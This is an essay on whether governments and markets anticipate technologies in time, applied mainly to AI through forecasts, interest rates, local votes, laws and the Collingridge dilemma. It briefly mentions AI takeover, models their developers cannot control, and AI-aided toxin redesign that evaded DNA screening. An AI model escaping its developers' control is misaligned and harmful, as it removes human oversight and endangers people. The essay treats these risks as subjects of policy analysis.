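The bias can also work the other way, because some successful debates are too dull to become famous. After years of public argument about sonic booms, the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, before Concorde had carried any paying passengers. In 1995, before any army had made much use of lasers designed to blind soldiers, governments agreed to ban them. If there are many cases like these, early debate may succeed more often than the famous examples suggest.

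Hindsight also affects how we judge these dates. We now count 1925 as a missed chance to stop leaded petrol because Henderson turned out to be right. If recombinant bacteria had caused an epidemic in 1980, historians would probably describe Asilomar as the meeting where scientists persuaded themselves to go ahead.

A fairer test would start with a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, which produced about 750 studies of subjects from genetic engineering to solar power. A researcher could follow each technology in those studies and count how often an early debate changed what people did with it. This list would still omit technologies that nobody thought worth studying until they were widely used.

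## Is public attention keeping up with AI?

Most of the earlier cases are easy to judge because they ended long ago, but AI is still changing from month to month. People have argued about AI openly for years, which they could not do with the atomic bomb. But a society can talk about a technology constantly and still expect too little of it, worry mainly about its immediate harms, or pass laws that take effect too late.

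### Most forecasts were too slow

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The biggest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen.

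| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
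| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most people on both tests, and critics accused him of believing the industry's hype. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario he calls especially aggressive.

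Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading low scores. Suppose a model's score on a test doubles every six months, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first gain of two percentage points and expects the same gain every six months would predict 10% after two years, when the score would be 32%. Todd also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one.

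These results cover only 18 months and lean towards tests that AI companies try hard to do well on. Forecasts about AI's use in the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

Expectations have been catching up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Prediction markets put similar milestones in the 2030s. The exact dates aren't very reliable, since rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, but forecasts made with different methods have all moved earlier.

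That is a sign that the forecasts were too cautious. If a researcher says 2047 today but expects to say 2040 next year, today's forecast should already be close to 2040. People who keep revising in one direction probably aren't learning enough from their earlier revisions.

### What would investors do if they expected transformative AI?

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using long-term interest rates to measure what investors expect from AI, because someone who buys a thirty-year bond may lose a lot by being wrong about 2050, while a survey respondent loses nothing.

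They argue that interest rates would rise whether investors expected AI to go well or badly. People who expect to be ten times richer in 2050 have little reason to save for 2050, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more interest. Share prices are a worse guide to investors' expectations, because they could go up or down. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today.

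In the standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the economy grow by more than 30% a year, which would give a real rate of over 31%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a different model, which gives about 35% for the same growth.

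Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly mistaken.

However, investors could also think transformative AI is possible but unlikely, which would barely raise interest rates. Suppose it might arrive in twenty years and then make the economy grow by 30% a year for a decade, instead of 2%. By the end, people would be about eleven times richer than they would otherwise have been, so £100 from a thirty-year bond would be worth about an eleventh as much to them. An investor who gives this a 10% chance will value the bond about 9% less today. Spread over thirty years, that adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the annual interest rate. A 50% chance would add about two points, and certainty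 more than eight. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI, but weak evidence that they had dismissed it.

Rates have risen a lot since then. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026), a Reuters analysis from August, put the real rate on thirty-year American government bonds at around 3%, close to an 18-year high. AI is partly responsible, mostly because it has led companies to borrow more. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, twice as much as in all of 2025. Governments were also borrowing heavily, and investors wanted higher returns to buy so many bonds. This may not be the rise that Chow and colleagues had in mind, since companies may borrow to build data centres because they expect large profits, whether or not the economy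 as a whole grows much faster.

Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, also reported a more hopeful explanation for Reuters. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that bond investors might be expecting AI to improve productivity. Even if he is right, a good decade for productivity would be a much smaller change than another Industrial Revolution.

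*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tries to separate AI from everything else that moves interest rates by looking at bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least three weeks. On the theory above, each release made investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. We can't tell from bond yields whether the extreme outcome they had in mind was unlimited abundance or human extinction, because money would lose its value in either case.

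Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the test with 47 releases, including many more open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. A model's capability made no clear difference. If investors had been learning about the technology's future, they should have reacted similarly to open and closed models.

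The original effect also looks suspiciously large. Björkegren calculates that, to explain the falls in 2023 and 2024, investors would have had to cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by a total of three percentage points. They must then have started at 3% or more, and a 3% chance every year comes to about 60% over thirty years. Few bond traders can have believed that in 2022. Alternatively, investors would have had to cut their forecasts of annual growth by between 0.6 and 3 percentage points, when the American economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

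The autumn of 2026 brought two more natural experiments, with different results. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes how the yield on thirty-year government bonds fell by 0.1 percentage points on 15 October, even though that day's inflation figures should have pushed it up. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) finds that when AI shares fell sharply in early November, the market's interest rate for the ten years starting in 2036 didn't fall. Brooks concludes that government debt, not AI, caused the rise in long-term rates. But AI shares fell mostly because of permits and regulation for data centres, so investors may not have changed their minds about the 2030s.

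Bond markets therefore suggest that hardly anyone with a lot of money to lend thinks transformative AI is close to certain. They don't show whether investors are preparing for it or have ruled it out.

### Water bills and superintelligence

Public attention to AI has clearly increased, whatever has happened to attention to the future in general. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll of Americans *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

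These answers don't show how far ahead people are looking. An illustrator who has lost half her clients may think AI is developing too fast, and so may a retired engineer who worries that nobody will be able to control it in 2045.

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which are local problems that begin when a data centre opens or soon after.

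A town can only vote on what it controls, and the only part of the AI industry these towns controlled was the data centre. A voter who was frightened of superintelligence had no ballot measure on that subject. Some people probably voted against the data centre for reasons that have little to do with water, so the votes don't show that the public cares about AI's water use but not about its effects on civilisation.

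The votes may also matter more in the long run than the reasons people gave for them. AI companies need data centres to train and run their models, and Brooks describes investors worrying about stricter permits after the election. If hundreds of towns refuse to host data centres, they could slow AI down even though nobody voted on that question, but companies could also build elsewhere.

In these votes people acted before the harm, at least where the data centre had not been built, which complicates the idea that voters reward politicians only for relief after a disaster. They could picture the building, the company had named the place, and the ballot question was simple. Few of AI's long-term effects are as easy to picture, locate or vote on.

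Some politicians do talk about the long term. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since said he wants the next Congress to start with a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

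In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The warning doesn't commit anyone to anything, but neither government can now say it hadn't thought of the danger.

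### Governments started early and finished late

With workplace accidents and leaded petrol, governments took decades to begin and then acted fairly quickly. With AI, Europe has done almost the reverse. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so negotiators had to write a new chapter for them halfway through. That chapter began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying another part of the law, on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

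| Date | Step | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| August 2023 | China's rules on generative AI take effect | GPT-4 is five months old |
| August 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | Models have just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Models score 40% on FrontierMath |
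| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | Models score 94%, and AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Not yet known |
| 2028 | Illinois requires its first annual audits | Not yet known |

China was much quicker, with binding rules in force 258 days after ChatGPT came out. Italy's data protection authority needed only about 120 days to block ChatGPT temporarily, because it could use an existing privacy law. These figures depend on the starting point. China's rules came into force only five months after GPT-4, so measuring from that release makes the same rules look like a faster response.

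The American laws are more modest than Europe's. California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York will require similar frameworks from developers with revenues above $500 million a year, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in September 2026, when it was earning about $65 billion a year by Todd's figures.

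Illinois went further. In July 2026 its governor signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). But the audits don't start until 2028. The wait between the signing and the first audit is about twice as long as models took to go from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect human-level AI within one to four years of early 2026. If the earliest of these forecasts are right, human-level AI will arrive before the first required audits.

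One advantage of laws like these is that they go out of date more slowly than detailed technical rules. A duty to report serious incidents applies to any model, however capable, whereas the EU puts its strictest requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. As companies learn to train capable models with less computation, some dangerous ones may fall below that threshold.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. They would then have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires any audits, but they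 face no fine for breaking these commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, from chatbots upwards, so the accord's title is less dramatic than it sounds.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The agency hasn't yet said what the new laws will contain, so it is too early to say whether they will come as quickly as the 2023 rules did.

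### Do people's searches lead to laws?

Public attention may have helped bring about some of these rules. In a hand-compiled list of AI regulation from 2015 to 2025, governments took about one regulatory step every seven months before ChatGPT's launch and one every month afterwards. The increase came without a major AI disaster, although disasters have prompted much of the safety regulation in other industries. Comparing the list with Google searches and a worldwide database of news stories suggests that public interest mattered more than press coverage. After accounting for how often people searched for AI, the number of news stories didn't help explain the regulation. More searches also predicted more positive news coverage later, but positive coverage didn't predict more searches.

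The statistical tests couldn't show whether public interest causes regulation. This is unsurprising, because searches, news stories and laws all jumped after ChatGPT launched, and almost anything else that jumped at the same time would also seem to predict regulation. The European proposal of 2021 came before ChatGPT, so it can't have been a response to it.

If public interest drives regulation, we would expect governments to be slowest to regulate AI tools that most people never see. There is some evidence of this. Programs that predict or design proteins could help someone make a toxin, but at the end of 2025 the United States, the European Union, Britain and China had no binding rules in force specifically for that risk. In the Paraphrase Project, researchers used AI to redesign known toxins and tested whether the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA would detect them. Detection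 was as low as 23% before the researchers worked with the software's makers to improve it, and as high as 97% afterwards. That improvement depended on a few specialists looking for the problem, not on public pressure.

Between January 2023 and September 2025, by one count, the share of American businesses using AI grew about eightfold, while the number of binding rules grew less than two and a half times. But counting laws is a crude way to measure how well governments are keeping up, because a single good law can cover every business in the country, and passing more laws might protect nobody if they are bad.

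### Does slow adoption give institutions enough time?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions much more time to adapt than one might guess from AI models' test scores. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations change the way they work. The later stages are usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the new source of power, which took decades. In hospitals, courts and power stations, where mistakes can do serious harm, people have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, and regulators can insist that they do.

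The figures on use give them some support. About 44% of American businesses were using AI by September 2025, on the count above, but it helped with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of that year. A firm counts as a user even if only two employees have a subscription. AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. In the survey that gave 2047 as the date when machines would be better than people at every task, the median date for the full automation of work was 2116, 69 years later. Much of that gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

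Whether slow adoption helps depends on the kind of harm. AI can't put most accountants out of work until thousands of firms have reorganised their accounts departments, and governments will be able to watch that happen. But a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank needs only one capable model, however few other people use AI. A model that its own developer can't control could also do harm before AI is widely used. So for job losses, *W* (the time a society has to respond) lasts until AI is widely used, but for the other two harms it could end as soon as the model exists.

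AI research also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument poorly, because the people who build the models can start using them the same day, without a regulator's permission or a new factory. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speedup is large, AI capabilities could advance far beyond what the rest of the economy has absorbed.

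Slow adoption also doesn't help unless somebody uses the time. Leaded petrol took years to spread across the United States, and Henderson had warned what would happen, but the country still waited almost fifty years to act.

### An argument about history

The two sides can interpret the same evidence differently, partly because they disagree about how technology develops. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the two sides "transformationalists" and "skeptics". They argue that the dispute depends on three questions that technical knowledge alone can't answer: whether a machine can be truly intelligent and whether we could tell, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating.

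The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of one S-shaped curve for an exponential. Both methods have produced bad forecasts. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that progress would shoot up "to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

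Fisher and Severini reduce the disagreement to whether innovations or bottlenecks come faster. Progress stagnates if new bottlenecks appear faster than people can get past them, and accelerates if innovations come faster, because each one makes the next easier. Economists have found that research productivity has fallen in many fields, halving about every 13 years by one estimate, so a sceptic could reasonably have guessed that progress would stagnate.

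They also warn that belief in transformative AI can help bring it about. A company that thinks human-level AI is inevitable will want to build it first, and so will its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. It is therefore important not to present forecasts as inevitable. Doubt could also have benefits even if the doubters are wrong, because governments that think the future is undecided are more likely to try to shape it.

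But since their paper came out in January 2025, some of what they treated as philosophy has turned out to be testable. One sceptical argument they describe is the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI trained on human behaviour would be unlikely to do better than people or find new insights. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The sceptics' prediction failed, although people can still dispute whether solving these problems counts as true intelligence, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The sceptics' doubts about how quickly AI will change the economy have held up better.

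### Which parts of the lag claim fit AI?

The first part, that technology is speeding up, fits AI's capabilities well, but so far it fits AI's effects on daily life much less. McCarthy's distinction between a power station and a light switch still applies, since an AI that solves a famous problem in fluid dynamics doesn't change a family's daily routine.

AI has made people talk more about what is coming, and forecasters have been expecting bigger changes sooner. This contradicts the second part, that people are paying less attention to the future. At least for now, it also counts against the third part, that rapid change makes people stop imagining the future. If that were true, interest in AI should have fallen as progress sped up. The last few years fit Shlegeris's view, that people expect more change once they have seen some, better than they fit Bigend's.

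Expectations lag mainly because people underestimate how different the future will be from the present. In December 2024, the typical AI researcher's forecast for AI progress in mathematics was nearly thirty years too late, even though these researchers think about AI for a living, so a government that asked them would still have been surprised.

The fourth part, that societies are unprepared, is about half right. Governments noticed AI unusually early, and companies are now legally required to publish their plans and report accidents. But governments mostly lack a way to check, before a model is finished, whether it is safe to build, and the legal power to stop it if it isn't. They may still have time to create both for harms that spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. However, if one user can cause harm with a single model, the laws in force at the end of 2026 would mostly just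 require companies to report it within 15 days.

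## How much can be decided before a technology's effects are known?

A government that writes rules for an AI system before anyone has built it has to guess what the system will do. If the government waits until millions of people use the system, changing anything may be slow and expensive. Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front).

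Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the lead in the petrol. By 1980 the harm was obvious, but changing cars meant changing the many other things that had come to depend on them.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

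Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better forecasts. Collingridge thought this was hopeless for a new technology, and advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. He meant decisions where they could find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where it would do little damage in the meantime.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Collingridge identified several features that make a technology hard to correct, including long construction times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A country that orders forty small power stations can stop after the fifth, but one that orders a single giant station can't change its mind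 halfway without wasting most of the money.

Collingridge also described a trap he called the "hedging circle". Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build extra power stations just in case. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which seems to prove the planners right, and nobody finds out whether insulating houses would have been cheaper.

Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. Collingridge worried that a few experts could dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the scientist whose industry-funded research kept leaded petrol on sale.

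Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was that a developer could go ahead with an unproven technology as long as other people could still change or stop it cheaply. Technology Liberation Front instead treats the dilemma as an implicit argument for restricting new technologies until their developers prove them safe.

Croy's main objection is that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. A carmaker in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. If prediction were impossible, nobody could tell whether the flexibility was worth the money. Croy thinks prediction is usually possible to some degree. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars. He therefore recommends that some, but not necessarily all,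 of the technologies under development be easy to correct.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, also argues that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. A new kind of engine still emits familiar gases, and regulators already know how those gases spread and affect people. Most of the big successes in environmental regulation since the 1970s involved familiar hazards like these. Regulators usually started late and then caught up, which works only if the damage in the meantime isn't permanent.

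Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly, yet the article counts it as a success. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could add several layers of protection to each reactor, and there were few enough plants for regulators to watch closely. These points answer fears about safety well, but they don't address Collingridge's other objection, that nuclear power stations were too big, slow and expensive to abandon if they turned out to be a mistake.

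### What careful foresight caught in 1937

In 1937 the US government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, an unusually thorough attempt to foresee the effects of technology. The report ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?* Its research director, William Ogburn, had already directed President Hoover's research on social trends, Godin notes. Ogburn thought if governments had foreseen the car, they would have built wider highways and planned their cities better.

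The report recommended immediate study of 13 inventions, including television, plastics, air conditioning, prefabricated houses, car trailers, petrol made from coal, crops grown in tanks, and a machine for picking cotton (Science News, *From the July 31, 1937, issue*, 1937).

The best forecast was about the cotton picker. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper digest of the report, quotes Ogburn asking whether the South's surplus workers would flood into northern and western cities, and whether governments would "plan and act in time". He warned that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic. Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, date the machine's spread to 1949–1964. By 1970 most of the South's rural workers had gone, though growing industries had also drawn them away.

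Heinicke and Grove call the changes in the South after the war "abrupt and unexpected", although Ogburn had described the danger twelve years before the mechanical cotton picker began to spread. People may have ignored him partly because others disagreed. In 1938, Scientific American's *Machines Pick Cotton, But* predicted very slow adoption and no "economic revolution", and for the next ten years that looked like the better forecast.

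Some other forecasts were too vague to be wrong. The report said that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities and bring factories to warmer regions. Others failed, such as the forecast that newspapers would be sent by radio and printed at home. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* records that Ogburn doubted this by 1947, because an ordinary printed newspaper was a cheap substitute.

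The 13 inventions did not include nuclear weapons, penicillin or radar, all of which mattered enormously within eight years. No amount of study in 1937 could have led anyone to list the atomic bomb with any confidence, because physicists had not yet discovered fission. A more careful search might have found penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had described in 1929, though *The Big Change* (Allen, 1952) recounts that it took years for people to realise what it could do. British scientists were already developing radar in secret, so more openness might have revealed it.

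The report did contain a reason to expect surprises like these to be rare. Nineteen important inventions from 1888 to 1913 took an average of 24 years to get from a patent or working model to the first practical use, another 14 to reach commercial success, and another 12 to become important. Because this process took about fifty years, a committee could learn most of what it needed by studying inventions that already existed. The war broke this pattern, and Allen thought the Manhattan Project had done in less than five years what might otherwise have taken a generation.

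Other forecasters have had similar results. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, and knowing a field well didn't help.

Computing may be easier to predict than other technologies. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* puts the average accuracy of forecasts from the 1990s at 0.76, and those about information technology were again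 more accurate.

A forecast can correctly predict a technology but misjudge its effects on society. In Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the sociologist Daniel Bell predicted a national computer network on which people would shop, pay bills and look things up. He expected it to have tens of thousands of terminals and to change intellectual life more than daily life. Bell thought no forecasting method was reliable, and preferred to lay out several possible futures for people to choose between.

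### When is it cheaper to wait?

If forecasts are this unreliable, it may be better to wait. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues this for AI using the "real option", a term from finance for the right, but not the duty, to make an investment later. A company that buys the field next to its factory can expand if orders grow and leave the field empty if they don't. Regulators can similarly hold off until they know more, and a new rule takes away some of that flexibility as well as imposing compliance costs. Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated, because laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product recalls already apply.

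Suppose that acting now costs 10, and there is a 20% chance that a technology will need correcting. If the government waits, it will learn whether a correction is needed before the technology does any damage, but a correction will then cost *L*. Waiting therefore costs 0.2 × *L* on average, which is less than 10 only if *L* is below 50. If a later correction would cost 30, waiting costs 6 on average and is the better choice. If it would cost 80, waiting costs 16 on average, and the government should act now.

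Entrenchment makes *L* grow. Suppose a correction would cost 20 today, and the cost rises by 20% a year as more firms and users come to depend on the technology. It will pass 50 after about five years. If the government expects a clear answer within three years, it should wait, at an average cost of about 7. If the answer will take eight years, the average cost of waiting rises to about 17. So a government needs to know whether the evidence will arrive before firms and users depend on the technology. With leaded petrol, they depended on it decades before the evidence arrived.

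Rapid progress makes it more likely that a harmful technology will do its damage before there is evidence of the harm. Suppose *L* is only 30, but the technology does a further 200 in damage if the evidence comes too late. The average loss from waiting is then 6 + 40*q*, where *q* is the chance that a harmful technology does its damage before the evidence comes. If *q* is 10%, the average loss from waiting is 10, the same as from acting now.

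Some harms may be impossible to correct at any price. If a disaster would cost 10,000 and nobody would see it coming in time, spending 10 to prevent it is worthwhile if its probability is above 0.1%. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities that precisely, so the same arithmetic could justify a precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. It seems reasonable to ask first for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen, like the one biologists have given for mirror bacteria.

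Rinehart argues that if existential risks are the worry, "detection is more important than prevention". This is right if someone can still act on what they detect, but detection wouldn't help with a mirror bacterium that had already spread.

A third choice is often available, which is to spend a little now to make a later correction cheaper. Suppose *L* is 80, but spending 2 today on keeping records and training inspectors would reduce it to 30. The total cost is then 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8, compared with 10 for acting now and 16 for simply waiting.

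This is roughly what Collingridge recommended, and it also partly answers Croy. Someone still has to estimate the probability of harm and have some idea of the costs, but the probability estimate can be rough, because with these figures the third choice is the cheapest at any probability between 4% and about 27%.

### A century of technology in ten years

The case for waiting is weakest if technology is about to advance much faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and the amount it does grows tenfold a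 year while the amount they do grows by 4%. AI would be doing nearly as much research as people after two years, and about nine times as much after three.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of progress in a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that timeline, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. People walk on the Moon in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

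A tenfold speedup in technology would cause problems because not everything can speed up equally. People can't think or talk ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. For example, the US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory committee meetings, a rule that may have delayed the first Covid vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliament would have a tenth of the time to read the evidence, hear witnesses and vote, but just as many new inventions to consider. This is an extreme case of what Rosa calls desynchronisation.

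The acceleration would also be uneven within science. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that depend mainly on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A society might therefore get new software for designing weapons well before new vaccines.

### What can be left to later AI?

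MacAskill and Moorhouse think that preparing for superintelligent AI takes more than alignment, which means making sure that AI does what people intend. They list ten kinds of "grand challenge", including AI takeover, new weapons, a small group using AI to seize power, the moral status of digital minds, and who owns resources in space. But many people who expect superintelligent AI think that only alignment matters in advance, because nothing else will help if it fails and AI can solve the other problems if it succeeds.

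They think people can't leave a problem to later AI if it arises before there is a trustworthy superintelligence. For example, someone might use a less capable AI to make a bioweapon. People also can't wait if they would lose the chance to act, if early decisions will set precedents that are hard to change, or if the solution takes years to put in place. Even with good advice, a government can't quickly train inspectors or reform a slow ministry.

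A fair agreement to share power is easier to reach early, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the veil of ignorance. Suppose two countries are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and whichever does will be able to dominate the other. Today both might prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a gamble on all or nothing, but once one of them has won, it will have much less reason to share.

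Problems that don't meet any of these conditions can wait. One might be how to defend against a weapon that only a superintelligence could design, provided that a trustworthy superintelligence exists before anybody builds the weapon. People can still prepare for such problems by making sure that good AI advice arrives sooner, is reliable, and is available to more than a few people. For example, a legislature that isn't allowed to use advanced AI would get no help from it in a crisis.

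### Will progress really be that fast?

The main doubt about this argument concerns its premise, because research needs more than thought. Suppose a drug company takes six years to find and design a drug and another six to test it on patients. If AI reduced the first part to a day, the whole process would still take six years, so it would be only twice as fast. For progress to be ten times faster, the steps that AI can't speed up would have to take no more than a tenth of the original time. AI could help by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations, but researchers will still have to follow patients for years to learn whether a drug prevents a slow disease. Most inventions also have to spread before they change society, which may take decades.

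This makes a century of technological progress in a decade doubtful overall, though much less so in software and mathematics, where AI has already solved hundreds of open problems. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's practical conclusions don't depend on the full tenfold speed-up. If technology moved only three times as fast, a president would still face twelve years' worth of change in a four-year term.

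Early rules may also address the wrong problem. The worked example assumed that acting now would remove the danger. If an early rule has only an even chance of doing so, the average loss from acting now is 10 + 0.1 × *L*, and waiting is better whenever *L* is below 100 instead of 50. Britain's embryo law seemed to miss cloning, and the first draft of the EU's AI Act missed models like ChatGPT's.

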